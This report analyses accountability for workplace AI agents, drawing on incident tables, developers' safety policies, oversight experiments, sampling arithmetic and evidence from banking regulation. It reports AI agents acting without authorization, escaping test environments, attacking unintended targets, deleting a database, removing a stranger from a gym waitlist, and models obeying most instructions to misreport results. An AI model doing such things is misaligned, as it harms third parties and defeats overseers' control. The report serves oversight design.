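| OpenAI and DseWiki, from May 2026 | No cheating in tests | Similar to incidents already disclosed | None | Report to the European Commission | Voluntary disclosure rules |
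| OpenAI and Medicare, June 2026 | Use published statistics only | The model acted without authorization | Chief strategy officer, who apologized | Parliamentary questioning and a government task force | Immediate notification and tighter network limits |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stay inside the test environment | Operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard | None | An investigation involving the FBI | Review of earlier tests |
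| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, January to July 2026 | No explicit limit on targets | A wrong setting, then the models' behaviour as well | None | Independent investigation by METR | Live monitoring and rules for outside testers |

Each explanation directs attention to a different person. "User error" points to whoever gave the instruction, but that can be doubtful, as a case outside any company shows. In August, Australia's cyber intelligence agency described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes early for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* collects the reactions. Some commentators blamed the user for what he had asked the assistant to do, although the first cancellation reportedly came before he had asked for anything. Another blamed the gym for having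 a system that was so easy to break.

Calling an incident a "misconfiguration" is often accurate, but it attributes the incident to an engineer and can make a decision sound like an accident. Somebody decided to rely on a single setting to keep Anthropic's models off the internet, and Anthropic accepts that it needed several barriers. Calling the engineer's setting the cause would leave that decision unexamined.

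Blaming a vendor raises the question of who chose the vendor and checked its work. Responsibility is hardest to assign when one organization runs another's model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests. AAP reports that 17 of them came from an Anthropic agent, and quotes a researcher who criticised Anthropic for the model's behaviour. But Anthropic points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic can fairly answer for how it trained the model, and the institute for the access it gave the model.

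Calling an agent "rogue" identifies nobody at the company as responsible. A bank with a rogue trader at least has someone to question, and the FSA examined the supervisors at UBS despite that label. An executive's apology provides a name, but not necessarily that of anyone who could have prevented the breach. Masad and Kwon both apologized, but in either case the company did not identify who had controlled the access that made the damage possible.

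These companies mostly treated the breach as the organization's failure and announced repairs that look sensible. But the public accounts do not include a named owner for each repair, which Lunney and colleagues insist on as part of blameless review.

We can't tell whether the companies held anyone to account internally or, if they did, whether they chose the right person. Companies rarely publish discipline, for good reasons that include employees' privacy and the risk of a dispute. Someone at AWS or OpenAI may have received a warning, lost a bonus or left. We know about UBS's cuts to staff pay only because a regulator reported them in a public notice.

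The sample is also skewed toward large AI developers, which have many people watching them and some reason to appear open. An ordinary company whose agent pays a bad invoice has no reason to tell anyone.

### Who decides under the developers' safety policies

AI developers have documents that assign decisions to particular people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out how each company judges whether a powerful model is safe enough to deploy. Both companies have revised their rules, but two published versions show the usual arrangement.

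Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and a designated staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment. Employees can report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's conduct can go to the board. The officer must keep the board informed of substantial cases. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision.

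Like the SM&CR, these arrangements attach a decision to a senior post before anything goes wrong, but neither specifies who answers when an agent breaks a rule. Anthropic's policy provides for "corrective action" when the company finds that someone has not complied with the policy itself, which is different from a model attacking the wrong target in a test. OpenAI's comes closest to doing so, since a person who formally accepts a risk can later be asked why they accepted it.

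The bigger weakness is that these policies concentrate on the decision to release a model, and the incidents mostly happened before that point. OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so it might never have come up for a release decision. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. Whoever approved running a powerful model with fewer safeguards probably ranked well below the chief executive.

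The policies also depend on someone recognizing that a model has become dangerous enough to trigger them. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts suggested OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*.

Both companies have shown they can stop work when they want to. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests within a day and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It has also built software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. In its posts, Anthropic describes all these decisions as the company's own and doesn't name the role that made them. The clearest equivalent of accountable owners are the "environment owners" lower in the organization, who had to test and repair their training tasks during the freeze. The company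 then had to certify each repaired task again before anyone could use it.

Duties to report have become firmer, partly because of outside pressure. In September OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* notes that OpenAI has also signed a voluntary European code that allows five days to report cybersecurity incidents and 15 to report serious harm. By the five-day standard, the Medicare email would have been more than three weeks late, though the code does not cover notices to an Australian agency. All these duties fall on the company, which still has to decide who sends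 the report.

Companies that only use AI often put one person in charge of governing it without giving that person enough power. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 industry report in which 42% of organizations put a single role in charge of AI governance, typically the chief information officer. That person often had no authority to halt a deployment when a risk appeared.

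## Can the accountable person see and stop what the agent does?

Anyone who answers for an agent needs to know what it is doing and be able to stop it. The case for naming an executive assumes that a budget provides this control, and the case for naming a supervisor assumes that daily contact does. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that shows how both assumptions can be wrong. Formal authority is the right to approve something, while real authority is effective control over it, which comes from information and initiative. A finance manager who must sign off every payment has formal authority over all of them, but has no real authority if they sign whatever the agent prepares.

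### What a job title did to managers' checking

Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, and three researchers at the consultancy BCG surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Twenty-three percent of the managers worked for organizations that listed AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts. The researchers then invited all the managers to take part in an experiment, and analysed the results of the 813 who did so and passed an attention check.

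Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions containing planted errors. All three groups got the same documents, but each group read a different introduction. The first group read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. The second read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, and the third group read that they came from Alex, a human employee.

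The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines recall (R) and precision (P). Recall is the share of planted errors that a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so a manager can't score well by flagging everything.

Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool label, and the employee label changed it by less than 0.01.

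The "AI employee" label had a different effect on managers whose organizations already had agents on their organization charts. It lowered their F1 score by about 0.07 from 0.44, or roughly 16%, and raised their requests for further review by 22 percentage points from 50%. When these managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents, they gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more. The human label caused no similar drop in checking, so the word "employee" alone cannot explain the result.

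These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026. A version with a new subtitle followed in July, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* cites the same 16% fall from the July version.

The subgroup result needs some caution. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, the subgroup had only about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the characteristics the researchers balanced across the groups, but does not mention organizational charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. The difference between the two kinds of organization is significant at the 5% level for checking and for further review, but only at the 10% level for blame. The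 researchers found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by AI use, industry or company size, which counts in the result's favour.

The introductions differed in the job title and also in how long the system had been in use. The tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a system less after it has worked for six months, whatever its title.

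The experiment rewarded managers for requesting further review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalized them for it if they had caught more. In the subgroup, the employee label made managers check less well, but their requests matched their performance better, and they were more likely to ask for help when they needed it. This makes the requests look less like passing the buck, which is how Wiles reads them. She told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road". A company would still have to pay for the second reviewer's time.

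Much of the coverage left out the finding that the "AI employee" label made little difference to most managers. BCG's summary of an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports 18% fewer errors found in a study of "more than 1,200 managers", without mentioning that the figure comes from a subgroup. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, applied the 18% to people in general. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also reported the drop in checking as a general result, and wrote that the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs. The March draft reported that the label had no effect on that worry. HCAMag and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, did include the finding about most managers.

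The experiment supports a warning that companies with agents already on their organization charts may check an agent's work less carefully when they give it a name and a title. It doesn't support extending that warning to all companies, as the first three accounts might suggest.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible and who can bear consequences. One manager they interviewed said that nobody would give the AI a poor review or withhold its bonus, but that a mistake was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass quotes another manager, whose organization has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

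Managers' answers show how large the gap can be. In organizations with agents on their charts, managers assigned the AI 19 of 100 points of responsibility for a mistake when they thought of it as a tool, and about 27 when they thought of it as an employee. The gap therefore exists without a job title, though the title seems to widen it. Either nobody bears the consequences for the agent's 27 points, or a manager bears them while believing that the agent was partly responsible.

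This could matter before a breach as well as after one. Earlier research on accountability found that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect to have to justify their judgement. A manager who feels that ALEX-3 would be responsible for an error has less reason to look for one. The experiment's results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers asked about responsibility only after the managers had finished checking.

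Wiles proposes giving every agent a human owner who is responsible if it does something wrong. Tim McGarr of BSI, the British standards body, wrote in a 2026 report that there was limited evidence that organizations consistently have clear owners of AI. Even an owner who accepts all 100 points needs a way to find the agent's mistakes, or the company has only created another moral crumple zone.

### How much one reviewer can catch

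Suppose the payments agent takes 2,000 actions a day and four of them (0.2%) breach policy. A reviewer checks 100 actions chosen at random and recognizes 80% of the breaches among them.

The reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing any particular breach, and so a 4% chance of catching it (0.05 × 0.8). The chance of missing it is 0.96, and the chance of missing all four is 0.96⁴, or about 85%. The reviewer therefore has only about a 15% chance of catching at least one breach that day.

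To raise that chance to 90%, the reviewer would have to check about 55% of the actions, or nearly 1,100. This is the share *f* for which 1 − (1 − 0.8*f*)⁴ = 0.9. At two minutes per action, the checks would take about 36 hours, a day's work for four or five people. Even then, the reviewer would miss more than two of the four breaches on average.

A reviewer may recognize fewer than the assumed 80% of breaches. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught only 41% of the planted errors. A missing approval is probably easier to spot than a mistake in a budget, but if the reviewer recognized only 41% of breaches, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 8%. Checking all 2,000 actions would raise that chance only to 88%.

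Checking too few actions is a much bigger problem than giving the agent a job title. In organizations with agents on their organization charts, the "AI employee" label cut the share of errors caught from 37% to about 30%. By the same calculation, that lowers the chance of catching a breach from about 7% to 6% for a reviewer who checks 100 of 2,000 actions.

Random checks are still useful for finding out whether an agent breaks rules. Over 21 working days with four breaches a day, the original reviewer has a 97% chance of catching at least one. Random checks are also good at catching sudden faults. If a new version of the model causes 100 breaches in one day, the reviewer will almost certainly see some of them. A supervisor can fairly answer for missing that many breaches in a day, or for a month in which nobody noticed any, but less fairly for missing the £14,200 payment, which was a single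 action on a single day.

Looking for rare breaches is also discouraging. This reviewer will see no breach on four days out of five, when a careful review and a careless one produce the same result. In work described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI systems become more reliable, companies find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. Reviewers may check less without being lazy or biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to themselves. In the model, very small differences in how well workers can check lead some of them to check far less, even though their employer would want them to keep checking.

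An employer can measure this by planting known breaches among the actions, as the experiment did with errors, and counting how many the reviewer finds. That would replace the assumed 80% with a measured figure and give the reviewer something to find. It might also help show how many agents one expert can oversee before tiredness causes too many mistakes, a question raised in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026).

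### Risk-based checks, limits and delays

A company can do much better than random checks, without hiring anyone, by focusing on the riskiest actions. Suppose a simple rule picks out the 200 riskiest each day, such as large payments, payments to new suppliers and changes to bank details. Suppose also that these include three of the four breaches. If the reviewer makes all 100 checks within that group, the chance of catching at least one breach rises from 15% to 78%, while the work still takes three hours and 20 minutes.

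PwC UK's *Human oversight* suggests that people at many companies often review routine, low-risk decisions but give limited or inconsistent scrutiny to decisions that need real judgement.

With risk-based checks, the reviewer never sees the fourth breach, which falls outside the group. If the rule is so wrong that all four breaches fall outside the group, the reviewer will catch none and may conclude that the agent is behaving perfectly. The company can guard against this by keeping ten of the 100 checks for actions outside the group. That lowers the chance of catching a breach from 78% to 74%, but over time it shows whether the rule is missing breaches.

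Spending limits do not depend on anyone noticing a breach. Suppose two of the four breaches are payments above £10,000 without a second approval, and the payment system now blocks them. A reviewer who checks 100 actions at random then has an 8% chance of catching at least one of the other two, down from 15% when all four could happen. The company is still better off because half as many breaches can happen. An executive who receives monthly figures on breaches caught could mistake the drop for weaker oversight, so the figures should include those that the system blocked.

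With a delay, a reviewer who spots a breach can still prevent the harm, though the delay doesn't help them spot it. If the agent completes its 2,000 actions in eight hours, it averages about four a minute. If a supervisor needs half an hour to notice a problem and switch the agent off, it will take about 125 more actions in that time. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped it by watching.

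If the company holds payments overnight, other people can check them too. Suppose each department gets a list of its pending payments, and there is a 50% chance that somebody objects to a bad payment. Together with 100 random checks, the company then has a 95% chance of catching at least one of the four breaches before any money leaves the bank.

| Arrangement | Reviewer's time per day | Chance of catching at least one breach | Breaches that get through, on average |
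|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random checks | 3 hours 20 minutes | 15% | 3.8 |
| About 1,100 random checks | 36 hours | 90% | 2.2 |
| 100 checks among the 200 riskiest actions | 3 hours 20 minutes | 78% | 2.8 |
| All 200 riskiest actions | 6 hours 40 minutes | 99% | 1.6 |
| A block that stops two breaches, and 100 random checks | 3 hours 20 minutes | 8% for the other two | 1.9 |
| An overnight hold with lists for each department, and 100 random checks | 3 hours 20 minutes | 95% | 1.9 |

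Who can change the assumed numbers matters more than the numbers themselves. The reviewer decides how carefully to look at each action. Somebody more senior usually decides how many hours the reviewer gets, whether the payment system has a block, and whether suppliers can wait a day for their money. So it is fair to ask the reviewer about the 100 checks and the executive about the rest. An executive who relied on random checks alone, knowing how little they catch, would find it hard to claim they took reasonable steps.

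### Breaches that look like ordinary work

All of these figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a breach has some chance of recognizing it. In a policy-invisible violation, the agent lacks a fact that determines whether its action breaks policy, and the reviewer often lacks it too.

In one example from Jie Wu and Ming Gong, who studied these violations at the software company Atlassian, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, an engineer who starts on Monday. The folder contains a staff handbook, a set-up guide and a file called "Team Reference Sheet". The agent shares all three, but the third is a planning document with guidance on pay that HR had put there temporarily and that only HR and management may read. Nothing in its name or location reveals this. A reviewer who later read the log would see a new engineer receiving onboarding documents.

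*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 60 cases like this one and 60 similar cases in which the action was allowed. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases (90–98%) and made mistakes in two to eight of the safe ones. The researchers read all 600 records themselves and corrected about 5% of the labels they had assigned to the cases beforehand.

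These rates show that a capable model cannot make up for facts it does not have. Newer models may ask more questions or look for the missing record, but only if they have reason to suspect a problem and permission to look. The rates do not measure how often agents break rules in real offices, because Wu and Gong deliberately hid the facts that mattered.

Another case is hard to catch by checking single actions. An agent reads a document that a business partner is allowed to see, then reads a confidential quarterly report, and then sends the partner a combined summary. Each step is acceptable on its own. A reviewer can spot the breach only by looking at all three steps together and knowing that the report is confidential. Reviewers should therefore sample whole tasks, even though each one takes longer to check.

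Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel, which keeps the missing facts in a map of the company's people, documents and access rules. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a copy of the map and tests whether the result would break any of seven rules, such as a restricted document reaching the wrong person. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. Sentinel made the right decision 93.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only the content the agent was sending.

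The researchers accept that these were favourable conditions. Sentinel's map was complete, whereas a real company may have no record that someone left a pay document in the wrong folder. Half of the test cases were breaches, while the payments agent breaches policy in only one action out of 500. If a checker like Sentinel wrongly held just 2% of the sound payments, it would hold about 40 a day alongside any breaches it found. A person could review those in under an hour and a half, which is far more productive than 100 random checks. But the reviewer would need to see why the checker held each payment, or they would see a normal-looking invoice and release it.

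Whether the £14,200 payment should have been approved depended on the warehouse's record of rejected goods. A finance manager without access to that record could have examined the invoice for 20 minutes and still approved it. Whoever decides what the agent and the reviewer can see therefore has more control over such a breach than the reviewer does.

Technically good work can also lead a supervisor to trust an agent too much. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gave eleven agents office tasks and checked both the technical quality of their work and whether they met the organization's other expectations. The organizational checks included most of the tests of whether an agent refrained from doing something. On 22 tasks, the agents passed every technical check 89% of the time but every organizational check only 44% of the time. The rates for people doing the same tasks, often with an AI assistant's help,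 were 53% and 28%, so giving the work back to staff would not necessarily have solved the problem.

### What people who oversee agents report

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, two researchers at Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by staff without technical training, and the practitioners worried about agents that nobody was monitoring. Almost all of the practitioners wanted a register showing which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are still running, and one said that companies have to start there.

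They also worried about inherited permissions. An agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who built it. A practitioner in healthcare explained that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent can reach those records too. The colleague may be the agent's named owner but not know who uses it or what they ask for. Nadella's remedy of a separate identity and narrow access would avoid this.

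In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on policy breaches as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails that way. Human oversight of high-impact decisions was rated highly critical by 40%. The company's product gives it an interest in these answers, but they are consistent with the fact that an automatic block stops more breaches than a person who checks a small sample.

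Some practitioners wanted to see an agent's written reasoning and which permissions were active when it made each decision, as well as a log of what it received and produced. They called the reasoning a "gold-mine" for finding faults. It can suggest where to look, but Anthropic had to withdraw conclusions about its own models that relied on such reasoning.

Even experts can trust an agent too much. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, admitted to being overconfident about her own autonomous agent.

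Stopping an agent is harder still when it works with other agents. "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" one practitioner asked the Credo AI researchers. A company's agent may pass a request to a supplier's agent, which may call on a third company's system without the first company's permission. Switching off the first agent does not necessarily cancel what it has already asked the others to do. The practitioners wanted a map of these connections to see what else a failing agent might affect. To stop a payment that has already reached a supplier's system, the agent's owner would also need to know whom to call there and have an agreement that the supplier will act.

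## Does holding a person to account make breaches rarer?

An owner who can see what an agent is doing and can stop it may still not bother to check or step in. Naming that owner prevents breaches only if expecting to answer for one makes them more careful. A simple economic model shows when this should happen, and evidence from banks, hospitals and laboratories gives some idea of whether it does.

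### When a penalty makes care worthwhile

Suppose the owner of the payments agent is deciding whether to test it on last year's rejected invoices before launch. The chance of a serious breach in the first year is q₀ without the test and q₁ with it. If a breach happens, d is the chance that it leads to a sanction for the owner, and S is what the sanction would cost them. The test costs the owner c, in extra hours, a later launch and perhaps a missed target. An owner who considers only their own interests will run it if

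d × S × (q₀ − q₁) > c

Suppose a breach has a 50% chance of leading to a sanction that costs the owner £100,000 in lost bonus and damaged prospects. If the test cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 4%, it is worth £3,000 to the owner (0.5 × £100,000 × 0.06), so they will run it if it costs them £2,500.

If the company splits the sanction equally among five people, each faces £20,000 and will spend at most £600. None of them runs the test, although it would be worthwhile for the five together. A single owner will also spend less, at most £1,200, if fear leads staff to hide breaches and d falls to 20%.

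Owners can also protect themselves without protecting the company. Suppose a memo that takes £200 worth of the owner's time would cut d from 50% to 40% by shifting some of the blame to the supplier. The memo saves the owner £1,000 in expected sanctions but does nothing to prevent a breach. It also lowers the value of the test to £2,400, so the owner writes the memo and skips the test.

The difference between q₀ and q₁ measures how much control the person has. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer who makes 100 random checks a day catches only about 4% of an agent's breaches, which would lower a 10% chance of a breach to 9.6%. The threat of the same £100,000 sanction therefore makes the checking worth £200 to the reviewer. An engineer who could rule out the breach with a payment block would have reason to spend up to £5,000 on it. Threatening someone who can't change the outcome doesn't make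 them more careful, so there is a practical objection to moral crumple zones as well as a moral one.

The formula leaves out conscience, pride and habit, which make many people careful without any threat. It also assumes that people know d and S, when most employees have only a vague idea of either.

### Bankers with less to lose

An experiment on real executives would have to give some of them less to lose than others, for reasons unrelated to how they run their companies. A change in American marriage law once did something close to this. Under the older rules, a husband's creditors could generally claim the property his wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married afterwards. A banker who married after the change therefore had less to lose if his bank failed than one who had married before it.

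*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Some bank managers had less personal liability because they married after a change in the law. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, recognized losses more slowly, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. These managers may have differed from the others in other ways, such as age, but the effects were largest for those whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if reduced liability was the cause.

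This is good evidence that people take fewer risks when they have more to lose. It probably applies to an executive who decides an agent's permissions and launch date, because those bankers also controlled the decisions that put their banks at risk. It is less relevant to a reviewer with a queue of payments. The effect may also be smaller inside a company, since few employers can threaten anything as serious as the loss of a family's property, though losing deferred pay comes closer than a written warning.

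### What the SM&CR changed

Most of the more recent evidence from Britain's regime for senior managers consists of opinions. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on interviews, the regulator's records and a survey of banks and insurers.

| Measure | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers who thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry | Opinion | 94% |
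| Firms that thought so | Opinion | 96% |
| PRA supervisors who found that it helped them hold individuals to account | Opinion | About 70% |
| Bank staff who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong | Opinion, from an independent annual survey | 58% in 2016, 66% in 2019 |
| Notices that a firm had disciplined a senior manager under the conduct rules | Count | 16 in about four and a half years |
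| Individuals the PRA had investigated since January 2016 | Count | 26 |
| Additional effect of the regime on cuts to executives' pay | Pay data | None confirmed |

The PRA acknowledged the need for caution when a regulator surveys the firms it regulates about its own rules. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms concerned. The staff survey is more independent, but the group it covered grew over the period, and it had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

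About 7,850 senior management posts came under the PRA, so the 16 notices amount to roughly one for every 2,200 years served in such a post. That low rate could mean that senior managers rarely broke the rules, or that firms rarely disciplined them when they did. Estimating d would require the total number of breaches, which nobody knows. Even the recorded breaches are an uncertain guide, since firms said that others recorded them inconsistently, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*.

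Only one person faced enforcement action in the regime's first six years, although the FCA had opened 53 investigations, according to *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. That person was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had mishandled a whistleblower's complaint. The Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, concludes in *TTF response to HM Treasury consultation on SMCR* (2023) that the regime failed in its aims because regulators were reluctant to use their powers. In the model's terms, the group is arguing that d was too low.

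Senior managers nevertheless seem to have taken the threat seriously. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry. Several said decisions had become more conscientious and more clearly recorded. Others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk, like the owner with the memo. The interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant the regime had failed. Some experts think its main purpose is to prevent problems. If so, a small number of enforcement cases could be a good sign.

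Any extra caution may also be concentrated among senior managers. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* summarizes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks by the trade association UK Finance. The survey found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff. That matters because engineers or junior managers often set AI agents' permissions.

Research on the first version of Australia's regime for bank executives produced similar findings. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) used a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organizations. Executives felt more accountable and reported more diligence. According to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, people also reported less groupthink in committees and more consultation of risk and compliance staff. These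 changes could plausibly prevent breaches, but self-reported diligence doesn't show whether breaches became rarer.

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarizes 58 consultation responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade bodies, and sets out plans to help halve the regime's administrative burden. The government concluded that several of the legal requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. But it relied on respondents' experience and gave no figures for misconduct or harm to customers before and after the regime began, so the paper does not settle whether holding a person to account makes breaches rarer. It does give good reasons to think that some of the paperwork is wasteful. For example, firms with many certified staff described thousands of annual assessments that added little.

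Two of the planned changes could affect agents. Parliament would no longer require annual certification of staff below senior manager, a group that includes the people who approve trading algorithms. It would also drop the legal duty to tell regulators about disciplinary action under the conduct rules. The regulators could keep versions of both requirements in their own rules. If they dropped the reporting duty, they would lose one of the few counts of how often firms discipline senior managers.

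### When answering for a decision improves it

An owner who takes more care may still make poor decisions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to somebody. This sometimes reduced their biases, sometimes made no difference, and sometimes made the biases worse.

Accountability helped most when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves. Those who found out only after deciding tended to defend their decision. The person asking also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out. People did better when they did not know what that person wanted to hear, because those who knew tended to shift their views towards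 it.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, but working managers show some of the same tendencies. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to answer for their views could lead them to emphasize either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015) lists further drawbacks from other research, including wasted resources and flawed performance reviews.

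These findings are about human judgement, so they should apply to decisions about agents too. If a finance director announces that the payments agent will launch on Monday and then asks an engineer to sign off its tests, the engineer knows the director wants approval. It would be better to tell the engineer before testing starts that somebody outside the finance department will ask how they chose the test cases. Similarly, a hearing held after the £14,200 payment will mostly produce justifications unless the people involved knew beforehand what they would have to explain.

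### Sharing a sanction with the manager

In the model, splitting a sanction among five people discouraged care because each could have run the same test. The result can differ if the sanction applies to someone who was profiting from the breach at no risk.

In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, Wu and Bayer (2025) tested this in a laboratory, with scandals in sport and business in mind. Each team of a contestant and a manager competed with another team for shares of a prize. Both members chose whether to cheat, and chance determined whose choice took effect. Cheating made the contestant's effort count for more, but an audit could uncover it and lead to a fine. In some sessions the contestant paid the whole fine, and in others the manager paid part of it.

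When fines were high, making the manager pay part of them significantly reduced cheating. Wu and Bayer's theory predicted that sharing low fines would increase cheating, because the contestant would have too little to lose. Cheating did not increase, even in two further versions with still lower fines.

An executive who demands a smaller backlog and collects a bonus for it is in much the same position as that manager. The company should therefore hold the executive to account for the target, as well as the engineer for the permissions. It need not divide a fixed sanction between them, because it can warn both. But holding more people to account has diminishing returns. If the engineer's test has already cut the chance of a breach to 4%, and a second person's check would cut it to 3%, the second check is worth only £500 to that person, even if they face the full £100,000 sanction.

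### Getting a machine to cheat

Under the model's assumptions, a person who fears no sanction makes no effort to behave well. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that most people do behave well when they act for themselves, but are more likely to cheat when they delegate the task to a machine. In several of the 13 experiments, participants saw ten die rolls in private and received one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by inflating their reports. When people made their own reports, about 95% were honest.

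Other participants had a machine make the reports, and how honest they were depended on how they instructed it:

- With written rules, people had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, and about 75% were honest.
- With training data, they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 50% were honest.
- With a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest.

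The rates were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how bad cheating makes people feel. Someone who writes a rule to report every roll as a six has to admit to themselves what they are doing, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

The experiment is therefore relevant to anyone who instructs an agent at work. "Clear the overdue invoices by Friday" resembles the experiment's dial more than its rules. A manager who gives that instruction may be honest and still prompt a breach they would never commit themselves. They can also say afterwards, perhaps sincerely, that they did not intend it. In the model, such an instruction lowers the moral cost, and it also lowers d because the employer will find it harder to show that the manager was at fault.

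A human clerk might refuse a dishonest instruction. In the experiments, people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. Ending the user's instructions with a plain ban on misreporting reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did, but usually did not eliminate it.

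The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Some recent models are far less willing to cheat, including Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments. The findings about the people who give instructions should last longer, although the stakes were tiny, since ten honest reports earned about 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

Köbis and colleagues found that people were not always less honest with machines than with other people. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die task, and they asked it of humans about as often as of machines. In the tax task they were slightly less honest with machines, intending machines to declare 83% of income and human agents 85%. The bigger danger at work may be that AI agents make delegation so easy that people do much more of it.

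These experiments do not test whether accountability would make people more honest, because nobody in them had to justify an instruction to anyone. Based on Lerner and Tetlock's review, a company could try requiring written rules for payments and other risky actions, and telling staff in advance that somebody outside their team will read a sample of their instructions.

### Stopping an agent in time

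Whether accountable people stop a faulty agent sooner is a separate question, and none of this research measured it. The model gives some guidance.

Suppose an owner receives a warning that may be a false alarm. If the warning is real and the owner ignores it, they have a 50% chance of losing £100,000, so their expected sanction is £50,000. Stopping the agent in time would avoid that, but the delay would cost the owner £10,000 in missed targets whether or not the warning is real. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the owner thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the warning is real. If the company no longer counts the delay against them, and the cost of stopping falls to £1,000, the owner will act on a 2% chance.

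Excusing people who stop an agent unnecessarily is therefore likely to work faster than heavier sanctions, which can also make matters worse. Switching off an agent shows everyone that something has gone wrong, so an owner who fears a hearing may first try to repair the fault quietly while the agent keeps running. Knight Capital's staff also tried to repair their router while it was running, though probably from confusion rather than fear.

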